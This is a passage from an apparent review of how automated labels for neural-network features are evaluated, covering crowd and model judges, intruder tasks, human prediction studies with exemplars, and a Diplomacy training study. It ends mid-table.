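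Combining ratings this way cut the number needed per image about threefold. Together with guided sampling, it cut the cost of 1,000 labels about 40-fold, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. The researchers checked the method on the trial's ten neurons, for which they had correct answers, with 600 images per neuron and nine workers per image. They chose a budget of 180 images and three workers per image for the main study, and expected the correlation at that budget to be off by about 25% with the flat prior and 20% with SigLIP's.

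### How the labelling methods ranked

The main study covered 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Five automated methods labelled every neuron. Linear Explanations chooses the concept that best predicts the neuron's activation over its whole range. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT also choose from lists of concepts, while MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use language models to write labels freely. The table gives the average correlation over the two networks for two ways of combining the crowd's ratings and for SigLIP as the only judge.

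| Method | Crowd, flat prior | Crowd, SigLIP prior | SigLIP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.114 | 0.213 | 0.269 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.146 | 0.188 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.085 | 0.104 | 0.129 |
| INVERT | 0.081 | 0.132 | 0.161 |
| MAIA | 0.072 | 0.113 | 0.145 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, but its lead was much smaller when SigLIP wasn't used to combine the ratings. The version tested here used SigLIP to choose its labels, so a SigLIP prior probably favours it. With the flat prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant on either network, and on the vision transformer it scored 0.102 to CLIP-Dissect's 0.093. Oikarinen and colleagues got the same ranking with a newer version of SigLIP as the prior, but this doesn't rule out the bias, because both versions may well favour the same labels.

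With the SigLIP prior, the ranking of methods is the same as SigLIP's own. With the flat prior, the last three methods are in a different order, but they are too close together to rank with confidence. So people and SigLIP agree on the top two methods, but the study provides little evidence about the rest.

The methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers suggest that these methods rely mainly on the strongest activations, which makes their labels too specific, and that their labels vary more in quality. An exemplar rating would have hidden the first problem. The language models were also modest by current standards (GPT-4o for MAIA and Llama 3.1 8B for Describe-and-Dissect).

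SigLIP alone judged labels about as accurately as 800 crowd ratings per label, which would cost $3.20. Crowd ratings with the flat prior were the best option only above about 1,000 ratings per label. But this comparison used the ten trial neurons, for which the researchers chose fairly unambiguous ImageNet categories that SigLIP is probably good at recognising. It may be less accurate for a label such as "long, thin objects".

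### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose compared people with language models on a task that needs no label. The rater sees five short passages. The feature fires with similar strength on four of them, and the rater has to pick out the fifth, an intruder on which only other features fire. A rater can do this by seeing what the four have in common. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

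The features came from SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model. The researchers served as the human raters, judging 10 to 20 sets of passages for each of 56 features. They shuffled the sets to avoid learning a feature's pattern from one set to the next. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations.

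They then correlated the human success rate on each feature with the success rates of five models. The correlation was 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, which found the intruder only 27% of the time, and between 0.77 and 0.84 for the four stronger models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest correlation, but with 56 features its margin of error runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.90, so the order of the four is uncertain. An automated judge that only compares the passages' embeddings, and so uses much less compute, reached 0.48.

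The four stronger models' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.85 to 0.91) than with people's scores. The models may share tendencies that people lack, but the human scores were also noisier. A person who finds 65% of intruders over 15 sets has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, compared with five points for a model tested on 100 sets. This noise would keep the correlation between human and model scores below 1 even if people and models found exactly the same features easy.

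Two people also did the task on 40 features, and their scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one of them and 0.69 with the other. The correlation between the two people is surprisingly high, given that each saw only three to five sets per feature. They may have seen the same sets, in which case an unusually easy set would raise both scores. The correlation would then overstate how well two people agree about the feature itself.

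Paulo and Belrose also found that people did better than the model on most features. They call this good news because it suggests that models don't succeed by finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. This supports using models as judges, but the raters were about two specialists who build these tools, and the task tests whether a model can judge features, not whether it reads labels as people do.

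### A match rate of 97% and a correlation of 0.74

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked a model judge of labels in *C²R*, which introduces a way to train SAEs meant to keep a single concept from being spread across several features. They wanted to know whether the features were still as easy to label. For each SAE, a language model labelled 128 features from 15 texts each. GPT-5-mini then used each label to predict whether the feature would fire on 15 new texts.

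In a user study, GPT-5-mini's judgments matched people's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between them was only 0.74. A gap like this can arise when nearly all the answers are the same. The following 1,000 invented answers would produce both figures:

| | Model: fires | Model: silent |
|---|---|---|
| Person: fires | 41 | 14 |
| Person: silent | 13 | 932 |

The person and the model give the same answer on 973 of the 1,000 texts, but a judge who always answered "silent" would match the person on 945. On the 55 texts where the person expects the feature to fire, the model agrees only 41 times, or 75%. Like kappa, and for the same reason, correlation gives these rare cases much more weight than raw agreement does.

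The gap can also arise when researchers compare scores for whole features. Suppose a person reads the labels of six features, answers 15 questions about each feature, and gets 15, 15, 14, 14, 13 and 13 right. The model's answers differ from the person's on one question each for the second, fourth and sixth features, so it gets 15, 14, 14, 15, 13 and 14 right. They agree on 87 of 90 answers (97%), but their scores correlate at only 0.59 because the features' scores are so close that a single answer can change their order.

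Jin and colleagues compare SAEs by their average scores over 128 features. Random errors on single features largely cancel out in these averages, so the lower correlation of 0.74 is probably good enough, provided the judge doesn't favour one type of SAE. The judge would be less reliable for deciding which individual labels to throw away.

A high correlation can also hide a constant difference. If a judge scored every feature ten points lower than people did, the correlation would still be perfect, but the judge would reject too many labels at any fixed cut-off. The intruder results show a bias in this direction.

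Jin and colleagues also replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 and found that the two models' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94. The results therefore don't depend much on which of the two they use. But the models come from the same company and could easily make the same mistakes, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either one judges as people do.

### How good a replacement has to be

People also disagree with each other, so none of these figures has a natural pass mark. The alternative annotator test sets one using a leave-one-out comparison like the one Shafran and colleagues ran on their directions, but it gives the model some allowance because a model is cheaper than a person. The model can replace the group of human raters if it passes the comparison with at least half of them.

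Suppose the allowance is 0.1, and a model does at least as well as the left-out person on 80 of 100 features, while the person does at least as well as the model on 85. The gap of 0.05 is within the allowance, so the model would pass with enough data. A pass therefore means that the model is close enough to a person to be worth the savings, though it may be slightly worse.

The test also uses the remaining people's ratings as the standard, so passing is informative when those people are careful specialists. But if they are crowd workers with a kappa of 0.2, a model could pass just by being less careless than they are.

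### Rating a label and using it

Even if a language model agreed perfectly with human raters, its ratings would not show that people can use the labels it approves. A rater sees a label and a handful of inputs, and answers a yes-or-no question. Someone investigating a network has to find the relevant label among thousands, notice what it leaves out, and work out what it implies for a problem no one has set up in advance. In some user studies, labels that had received good ratings did not help people.

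Researchers who use model judges mostly claim less than this objection assumes. Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard and accept model judges only insofar as their judgments correlate strongly with people's. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise treat SigLIP as a cheap alternative for those who can't afford enough human ratings. On this view, a model judge is a tool for ranking labels or methods, and the realistic alternative is often a few careless human ratings or none.

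They can also reply that a prediction rating is already a simple use of a label, since the rater has to apply it to inputs she has not seen. This is a fair answer to critics of exemplar ratings, but it works less well when a model does the rating, because the model may correctly apply a label that most people would not understand. For example, SigLIP will do well with the label "ibex", but a crowd worker who doesn't know what an ibex is will do badly.

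The most direct reply is to show that labels with better ratings are also more useful for another task. Oikarinen and colleagues used labels from four of the methods to look for neurons that could recognise categories on which the network was not trained. For each new category, a program picked the neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the category's name, then measured how well that neuron's activation separated images of the category from other images. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

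| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.787 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| INVERT | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.679 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.697 | 0.723 | 0.692 |

The best-rated method also found the best neurons on all three image collections, though it beat CLIP-Dissect by only 0.001 on Places365. This is some evidence that the ratings measure more than raters' tastes. But a program chose the neurons by comparing embeddings, so the test shows that the labels were useful to a program, and a person might have chosen differently.

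## Do labels help people predict when a feature fires?

To test whether labels help people predict when a feature fires, researchers need to compare people who had a label with people who didn't. Only one of the studies below tested human labels, automated labels and exemplars on the same inputs. The others measure how well people predict from exemplars alone, or compare two kinds of automated label.

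### What a label has to beat

In the basic test, a person reads a label and then either picks the inputs that should make the feature fire or writes some. Simulation and detection scores come from giving a language model much the same task. How to interpret the person's accuracy depends on the baseline.

The easiest baseline to beat is no information, where someone choosing between two inputs will be right about half the time. For image models, researchers can also show a synthetic visualisation, an image that a program has altered step by step to maximise the feature's activation. The hardest baseline to beat is exemplars alone.

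The invented feature from the first section, which fires on "stop" after "don't", "can't" or "won't", shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a reader sorts the same twenty snippets and makes no careless mistakes.

| Baseline | Accuracy without the label | Accuracy with the right label | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Ten exemplars, all "don't stop" | 80% | 100% | 20 points |
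| Ten exemplars covering all three contractions | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The 20-point uplift in the middle row is also optimistic, because it depends on the label's writer having seen more than the reader. An explainer that saw the same ten exemplars would probably write "'stop' after 'don't'", a rule the reader would have found without help. Exemplars are hard to beat because a label usually just summarizes them. It can only help a reader who has the exemplars if its writer noticed something she would miss. She can also match a new input to the exemplars by eye, without putting the pattern into words.

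A label that helps people predict only as well as the exemplars do can still be useful. One sentence takes less time to read than ten passages, and people can search thousands of labels by keyword. The benefit in that case is speed, which a study should measure too.

### How much exemplars help on their own

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested synthetic visualisations of features in Inception V1, an older image classifier, and included exemplars as a simple baseline. Participants saw nine images that activated a feature strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

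Participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs, 82% when they were synthetic, and close to 50% when there were no reference images. The photographs were only meant to be a baseline for the synthetic images. Participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs on the questions they got right.

Only ten people took part in that experiment, but a second one with 23 people gave a similar result, 91% against 72%. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. The number of exemplars mattered more, and accuracy fell to 73% when people saw a single strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones.

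Participants in this study read no labels, and they were already 92% accurate, so even a perfect label could have added only eight percentage points. Borowski and colleagues made the test as easy as they could by drawing the new photographs from the two extremes of each feature's activations, because they wanted to know the most that people could learn from such images.

### A sentence in place of ten pictures

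Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, tested whether a sentence can replace example pictures in helping people predict when a feature fires. Their features were clusters of photographs from two networks, SeLa and MoCo, trained without human labels. Each network had 3,000 clusters, from which the researchers sampled 70.

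They chose the 70 clusters to cover a range of purity, which measures how closely a cluster matches a single category of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

purity = 1 − H / log K

H is the entropy of the ImageNet categories in the cluster, a measure of how mixed they are, and K is the number of categories, 1,000. A cluster from a single category has a purity of 1, one split evenly between two categories has 0.90, and one split evenly among a hundred has 0.33. The researchers took ten clusters from each of seven bands.

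Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw either ten random exemplars from a cluster or a label for it, then picked which of two photographs belonged to the cluster. Every condition used the same pairs. Each cluster had 20 pairs, and three workers judged each pair, so each percentage in the table below is based on 600 answers. In the label conditions, workers could answer only one question a day about any given cluster, to keep them from learning the cluster from the photographs.

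Laina and colleagues collected the human labels by hand and in one place call them expert descriptions, so crowd workers probably did not write them. For the automated labels, a captioning program wrote a caption for every photograph, and a second program picked one caption to stand for the whole cluster. It chose the caption s with the lowest value of

(average distance from s to the cluster's other captions) − (average distance from s to captions in other clusters)

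The distances come from sentence embeddings. Suppose "an animal outdoors" is at an average distance of 0.25 from the captions in its cluster and 0.50 from the rest, while "a bird on a branch" is at 0.30 and 0.80. Subtracting the second distance from the first gives −0.25 and −0.50, and the program picks the label with the lower value, "a bird on a branch". Like the penalty in MILAN, the subtraction is meant to keep out labels that would fit almost anything.

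The table shows how often the workers chose the right photograph, in percent:

| Purity | SeLa: exemplars | SeLa: human label | SeLa: automated label | MoCo: exemplars | MoCo: human label | MoCo: automated label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 78.7 | 89.8 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 93.3 | 93.8 | 95.0 | 90.7 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 92.7 |
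| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 98.8 | 96.3 | 96.8 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 97.8 | 98.7 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| Average | 94.2 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 96.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Averaged over both networks, workers were right 95.5% of the time with ten exemplar pictures, 94.6% with human labels and 93.6% with automated labels. Workers did far better than guessing with either kind of label, but no better than with the exemplars. The exemplars did better than the human labels in nine of the 14 rows, tied in two and did worse in three.

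The results are oddest in the lowest band, where human labels beat exemplars by 12 points for SeLa but lost by almost as much for MoCo. Laina and colleagues note that these clusters often contain blurry or grainy photographs. The label "low quality photo" makes that obvious, whereas someone who looks at ten blurry pictures may search for an object that they share. But each cell contains only ten clusters, so a few good or bad labels could move its result by several points.

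The pattern is more regular without the lowest band. Workers then got about 2% of answers wrong with exemplars, 3% with human labels and 4% with automated labels.

The human labels were better than the automated ones overall, but only by about one point. They did better in ten of the 14 rows, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. The captioning program is also very old. It could only choose among captions of single photographs, so it did badly on clusters that shared a material or a shape. It labelled one cluster of felt objects as a tennis ball, and a cluster of black circles as a cup of coffee. A current model that could process all the photographs together would probably avoid both mistakes.

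Workers did better with example images than with labels, even when the labels were correct by definition. For 20 ImageNet categories, they scored 99.0% with ten exemplars and 95.6% with the category's official name. The names include "admiral", which in ImageNet is a butterfly, and "lesser panda", which many people know as the red panda. Someone who doesn't know the word can't use the label but can still see what ten photographs have in common.

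Laina and colleagues replaced ten exemplar pictures with a one-sentence label. People did nearly as well with the label, but the results don't show whether it would help someone who already has the pictures. Feature browsers such as Neuronpedia show both, so comparing pictures alone with pictures plus a label would be closer to how people use labels in practice.

### Easy choices hide bad labels

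Most of the scores in the table are above 90%, which leaves little room for differences between labels. The test is easy because the wrong photograph comes from a random cluster, so workers can choose correctly even when the label is imprecise. If a cluster contains only spaniels, a worker who reads "a dog in a field" will still pick the spaniel over a bus.

Laina and colleagues also ran the test with the wrong photograph drawn from the most similar cluster. Accuracy with exemplars then fell to between 55% and 75%, averaging about 64% for both networks. Part of this drop was due to the clusters rather than the workers. There were three times as many clusters as ImageNet has categories, so the networks often split one idea into several clusters, and no one could reliably tell some neighbouring clusters apart. Other neighbouring clusters differ visibly. SeLa, for instance, had one cluster of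 snow leopard portraits and another of snow leopards at full length, and separate clusters for beach and indoor volleyball.

The label scores come from the easy version of the test. On the harder version, many automated labels would have been useless, because the program gave the same caption to many clusters. SeLa's 3,000 clusters received only 2,136 different captions, and 27 clusters shared "biological species perched on a branch". If both photographs come from clusters with that label, the reader can only guess. This would happen in less than one in a hundred questions if the wrong photographs were chosen at random.

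A second measure suggests that the easy test, a choice between two photographs, also missed a difference between human and automated labels, which scored almost the same on it. The researchers typed each label into an image search engine and checked whether the network put the resulting images in the correct cluster out of 3,000. For the clusters from the crowd study, it did so for 18.4% of the images found with human labels and 12.6% of those found with automated ones. This measure used a search engine instead of people, so the difference may not be the same for them.

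In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test of Borowski and colleagues on nine image models before making the choice harder in another way. They tested 84 features per model, with 30 crowd workers per feature. People scored around 80% with exemplars for every model, and lower with synthetic images, which the researchers made for all but the two vision transformers. Features in larger and more accurate models were no easier to predict than those in Inception V1.

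For two of the models, they then replaced the most extreme new photographs with less extreme ones, keeping the exemplars the same. When the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the feature's activations instead of the very top, accuracy dropped sharply with exemplars and almost to chance with synthetic images. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The features that people had found easiest did not reliably remain the easiest.

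A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the feature more strongly than 99 out of 100 others do, so it is not an obscure case. People who had seen only the top exemplars had apparently learned what activates the feature most strongly and not much else. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations tail off smoothly, with no separate group of extreme images, which makes it less likely that the exemplars showed a different behaviour.

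Labels may be most likely to help here, because a writer who has seen both weak and strong activations can describe both in a sentence, as the label that covered "buff" and Buffy did in the first section. Someone shown only the top exemplars has no way to know about the weak activations. But researchers could also show people exemplars from the whole range, which would be the fair baseline for such a label. The study includes no labels, so it doesn't show which would help more.

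### Right answers for the wrong reason

A choice between two inputs can also overstate what people have learned. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues reran the test on two of the models from Zimmermann and colleagues, but replaced the strongly activating exemplars with images from the middle of each feature's activation range. People can learn almost nothing from these images about what the feature responds to, so accuracy should have been 50%. It was 53% for one model and 60% for the other.

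The participants could still see the weakly activating images and seem to have chosen by elimination. If those images all show corn and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other is more likely to activate the feature strongly. Three participants in Borowski's study had said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

This is fair in a sense, since knowing what doesn't activate a feature is part of knowing the feature, but it changes what the scores mean. With the usual exemplars, people had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the other model, a vision transformer, so ResNet-50's features look slightly easier to predict if the baseline is 50% for both. But with baselines of 60% for ResNet-50 and 53% for the transformer, the gains are 23 and 27 points, which reverses the order. A study that attributes all accuracy above 50% to a label could misjudge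 the label's effect in the same way.

Colin and colleagues therefore asked people to click where they expected a feature to fire in a new photograph, instead of choosing between two images. Participants first saw nine strongly activating photographs, heatmaps showing where the feature fired in each, and a synthetic visualisation. The features came from SAEs trained on six vision transformers, and 377 people passed the quality checks.

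The score depends on p, the share of the photograph's pixels where the feature is no more active than at the clicked point, and on m, the same share for the photograph's average activation:

s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

If m is 0.7, a click on a pixel with p = 0.94 scores 0.90, and a click on a pixel with p = 0.35 scores 0.25.

Under Colin and colleagues' formula, random clicking averages 0.75 − m/2, which is 0.5 only when m is 0.5, not for every feature as they write. When a feature fires on one small spot, most pixels fall below the average activation, so m is higher and random clicking scores lower, 0.40 in the example. The scores are still usable, but comparing them with 0.5 understates how well people do on features that fire in a small area.

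The median score, multiplied by 100, ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for ViT-B, one of two models trained on labelled images. People did better on models whose features fire in small areas, and the error in the formula probably makes that difference look smaller than it is.

People can therefore locate many SAE features without a label. But the heatmaps and the synthetic image may have helped as well as the exemplars, so the result doesn't show how well people do with exemplars alone. Random clicking is also a weak baseline. Many features fire on objects, so someone who ignored the explanation and clicked on the most prominent object would probably beat it quite easily. Testing a group that saw only the new photograph would show how much the explanation contributed to the scores of 71 to 86.

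Other participants in the study wrote their own labels for about 300 features per model, and CLIP, a model that matches text with images, scored how well each label fitted the regions where the feature fired. People tended to name features better in the models whose features were easier to locate, though six models are too few to say much about the link. Confidence was a poor guide to performance, since people were most confident about their labels for DINOv2, whose features they located worst and named second worst.

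The researchers could have tested the human labels directly by adding one step. They would have given each label to a new participant, without the pictures, and asked her to click.

### Writing text that makes a feature fire

For language models, Boggust and colleagues had people write the inputs themselves, to test whether a label in a structured notation, which they call a semantic regex, helps people more than an ordinary sentence. The notation has three main parts. A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches all forms of a word, and a field matches anything in a category, so [:field color:] matches "red" and "blue". Labels can combine these parts or restrict them to a context such as politics.

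Twenty-four AI experts from the researchers' own organisation took part. The study used 12 SAE latents from GPT-2 as features, and GPT-4o mini wrote both kinds of label from each feature's top exemplars. Each participant read three labels of each kind, all for different features. For each label, they wrote three phrases that should make the feature fire and one near miss, a phrase that almost fits the label but should not make the feature fire.

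Boggust and colleagues scored each set of phrases by subtracting the near miss's activation from the highest activation among the three positive phrases. If the positives reach 6, 9 and 2 and the near miss reaches 7, the score is 9 − 7 = 2. A low score like this means the reader found a phrase that makes the feature fire but didn't know which similar phrases wouldn't.

They used the highest of the three positives because small quirks in how a model splits text into tokens can lower a good phrase's score. But this makes the measure forgiving, since positives of 9, 0 and 0 score the same as three 9s. A cautious reader can also do well by writing a "near miss" that is unrelated to the feature. For a feature that fires on times followed by "p.m.", "I like gardening" would get a perfect zero, but it wouldn't show that she knows the "p.m." is essential, as "see you at 8 in the evening" would.

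Readers of the structured labels scored at least as well as readers of the other labels on nine of the 12 features. This is weak evidence that the notation is better, because each label had about six readers and the nine include ties. Boggust and colleagues say they designed the study for qualitative insight, and the individual cases are more informative than the count.

| Feature fires on | Structured label | From the natural-language label |
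|---|---|---|
| Forms of "expected to" | [:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:] | "frequently used to indicate anticipation or prediction" |
| Times followed by "p.m." | [:field time:][:symbol p.m.:] | "specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format" |
| Days of the week in full sentences | [:field days of the week:] | "days of the week indicating specific events" |

The remark about anticipation is true of most sentences that contain "expected to", but the feature doesn't depend on anticipation. The remark misled the participant from the first section, whose near miss was "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to". The structured label's format doesn't allow such a remark, and people who read that label wrote near misses that didn't activate the feature.

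In the "p.m." case, the sentence was accurate, but one reader took it to mean any time in the evening and left out the "p.m." Everyone who had the structured label included it. The notation helped here because it showed the string that had to appear, though a good sentence could also have shown it.

The result was reversed for the days-of-the-week feature, where readers of the natural-language label did better. Readers of the structured label often wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. Readers of the natural-language label wrote whole phrases, which activated it much more. The feature fires more strongly on full sentences, but neither label included this information. The natural-language label probably helped because the words "specific events" prompted people to write more, not because they understood the feature better. A test in which people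 sorted ready-made sentences might have shown no difference between the labels.

Model scores favored the other format. Across 100 features per layer of GPT-2, the natural-language labels averaged 0.86 on detection and the structured ones 0.81. Boggust and colleagues found that the model sometimes misread the structured notation, while people learned it from a short introduction and asked more questions about the natural-language labels. These averages don't cover the same features as the user study, which included only features whose labels both scored above 0.75. Still, they also suggest that the best label format for a model may not be the best for people.

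Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes help people build accurate mental models of features. Their study supports the narrower claim that the format of an automated label affects what people do with it. The study included no human labels and no group without a label. Exemplars alone would have been the natural baseline, since people can find patterns in unlabeled passages, as they did in the intruder task.

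People shown exemplars could plausibly have done best in this study. Ten passages with "expected to" highlighted would make the rule obvious without suggesting anticipation. Ten passages with a day of the week highlighted would all be full sentences, so a reader who imitated them would avoid writing "Monday" on its own. Adding an exemplar group the same size as each of the other two would have taken a dozen more participants, each spending about ten minutes on the survey.

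## Do labels help people predict what a model does?

A person who can tell when a feature fires knows how the model processes its input. To predict what the model will do, they also need to know how the firing affects its output. Researchers have tested this second kind of knowledge much less often than the first, and mostly with explanations other than feature labels.

### From firing to behaviour

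After "don't stop", the invented feature might make the model more likely to predict "now", or it might have almost no effect because other features carry the same information. Readers can't tell which from a label that describes only when the feature fires.

Even when a feature drives the output, it may be too rare for its label to help people much. Suppose a reader has to choose which of two replies a model gave, and a label makes the answer obvious whenever its feature is involved. If the feature is involved in 4% of cases and she guesses in the rest, her accuracy rises from 50% to 52%.

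The behaviour a label describes can also be hard to spot. The label "Proposes peace while planning an attack" may describe a feature correctly, but a reader who sees only the peace proposal can't tell whether an attack is coming.

### Simulatability and the no-explanation baseline

Simulatability is a person's ability to predict a model's output on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two tests of simulatability, an idea taken from a 2017 proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an edited version of the input.

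Some earlier studies showed people an explanation of the output they were supposed to predict, which can give the answer away. LIME, for example, lists the parts of an input that pushed a classifier towards its answer, along with the predicted output. In their forward test, Hase and Bansal explained only the examples people learned from, and they measured accuracy before and after people saw those explanations. They also balanced the inputs the model got right and wrong, so that people couldn't succeed by giving the true answer.

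Thirty-two undergraduates tested five explanation methods on two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for income records. Without explanations, they correctly predicted 63% of outputs for reviews and 71% for income. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on the income records, and a method that points to a similar known case raised it by 10 points in the counterfactual tests. Only these two of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant, and about one in 20 would be by chance. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped.

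Each student took the test without explanations first, so practice could also have raised the later scores. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this by giving each condition to different people, 1,150 crowd workers in all. The workers studied images with heat maps of the pixels that influenced a classifier, then predicted its answers on new images without heat maps. One control group saw no heat maps, and another saw uninformative ones that did not depend on the classifier. The table averages accuracy over three sessions:

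| Task | No heat map | Uninformative heat map | Best of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| ImageNet images, half of them misclassified | 60% | 56% | 60% |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. A heat map that covers the snow makes this rule obvious, and anyone can apply it to a new photograph. The ImageNet errors probably had no single cause like this. Feature labels might likewise help most when the model's behaviour depends on one thing that people can see and name, but Colin and colleagues did not test labels. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes further work in which heat maps did not help people predict the answers of a model that responds to questions about images.

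Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, automated the test by having GPT-4 make the predictions. Their questions describe unusual scenarios on 12 safety-related topics, and a language model answers yes or no. GPT-4 sees ten similar questions with the model's answers, with or without explanations, and predicts the probability of "yes" on a new one. If the true probability is y and GPT-4 predicts p, the error is

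KL = y log(y / p) + (1 − y) log((1 − y) / (1 − p))

For example, predicting 60% when the true probability is 80% gives an error of 0.09.

Without explanations, the average error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. The four kinds of explanation were similar questions with different answers, the model's own reasoning, and two types of lists of influential words. None of them reliably reduced the error, and their averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.10.

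GPT-4's predictions improved when an explanation contained the right information. On an artificial model with a known rule, a vague handwritten explanation cut the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. The four methods also gave no clear overall benefit to ten people who made the same kind of predictions for part of the benchmark. But some explanations helped these people on hiring decisions, where GPT-4 gained nothing, so Mills and colleagues recommend using the benchmark to supplement human tests.

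### Hypotheses about a model learning Diplomacy

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*) ran what they believe is the first human study of whether SAE features are useful for a later task. They wanted to know how the behaviour of a language model, Qwen3-235B, changed as they trained it to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other.

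The SAE belonged to a different model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, which read the transcripts of the games. The SAE's features therefore describe the text the player wrote and can't show what happened inside the player. For each feature, the researchers calculated whether its activity rose or fell over training. A hypothesis combines a feature's label with this direction, as in "agents increasingly adopt imperial personas with royal titles".

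The hypotheses came from three sources:

- Single SAE features, each labelled by a language model.
- Groups of features with similar labels, which a language model combined after dropping those it had rated as uninteresting. Yan and colleagues call these Meta-Features.
- A summariser that did not use the SAE. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.5 proposed hypotheses from the summaries.

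The summariser is the baseline that the features have to beat. People wrote none of the hypotheses, so the study can't compare human labels with automated ones.

In the first user study, three developers of the Diplomacy training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing their source. They judged whether each was helpful, meaning that they would want to explore it further and could do so, and whether it was interpretable, meaning that they could apply it easily and unambiguously to new examples. The table gives the average of their yes-or-no answers:

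| Source | Hypotheses | Helpful | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | 14 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Grouped features | 20 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Single features | 20 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The filter probably explains some of the gap between grouped and single features, because the single features were a random sample from a list of 200 and had not gone through it.

### When language models used the hypotheses

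Yan and colleagues then tested whether the hypotheses helped language models tell early training from late training. Three models read two 250-token extracts, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and chose the one from later in training. They did this with and without a hypothesis, and the uplift is the difference in accuracy.

The ranking differed greatly from the experts'. Grouped features helped significantly in 90% of cases (26 of 29), single features in 45% (9 of 20) and the summariser's hypotheses in 21% (3 of 14). The hypothesis about imperial personas had an uplift of 47 points.

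The way the researchers chose the extracts could produce uplift even for a false hypothesis. When testing whether a behaviour increased during training, they took the late extract from text that showed the behaviour, but chose the early extract at random. Suppose the hypothesis is that royal titles become more common, but they actually appear in 10% of extracts throughout training. The late extract in the test will always have a title, while the early one will have a title 10% of the time. A reader who picks the extract with a title, and guesses when both have one, will be right 95% of the time.

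Yan and colleagues also tried choosing both extracts at random. The average uplift hardly changed: it stayed at 8.3 points for the summariser and fell from 8 to 7 points for features. This suggests that the original selection did not create the average benefit, although it could still have inflated the results for particular hypotheses. The summariser looks about as useful as the features when judged by average uplift, but not when judged by the share of significant results.

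The three models agreed with each other much more when they had a hypothesis, with kappa rising from 0.04 to 0.61. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the hypotheses supply a genuine shared signal. But giving the models the same hypothesis would usually make them agree more, whether or not it is correct.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether an uplift could be luck when readers judge the same items with and without help. It uses only the answers that change. Suppose people judge 40 pairs of extracts twice. With the hypothesis, 12 pairs change from wrong to right, 3 change from right to wrong, and 25 stay the same. The uplift is 9 out of 40, or 22.5 points, and the test statistic is

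(12 − 3)² / (12 + 3) = 81 / 15 = 5.4

If the hypothesis had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a statistic at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). The exact version of the test, which is better for small samples, calculates the probability that 15 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 3, giving p ≈ 0.035.

### When people used the hypotheses

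In the second user study, 32 volunteers did the same task. Each judged five pairs of extracts without a hypothesis, then the same five pairs with one. The full results are:

| Hypothesis | Source | Supposed change over training | Accuracy | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres of sovereignty | Grouped features | More | 1.00 | +0.52 |
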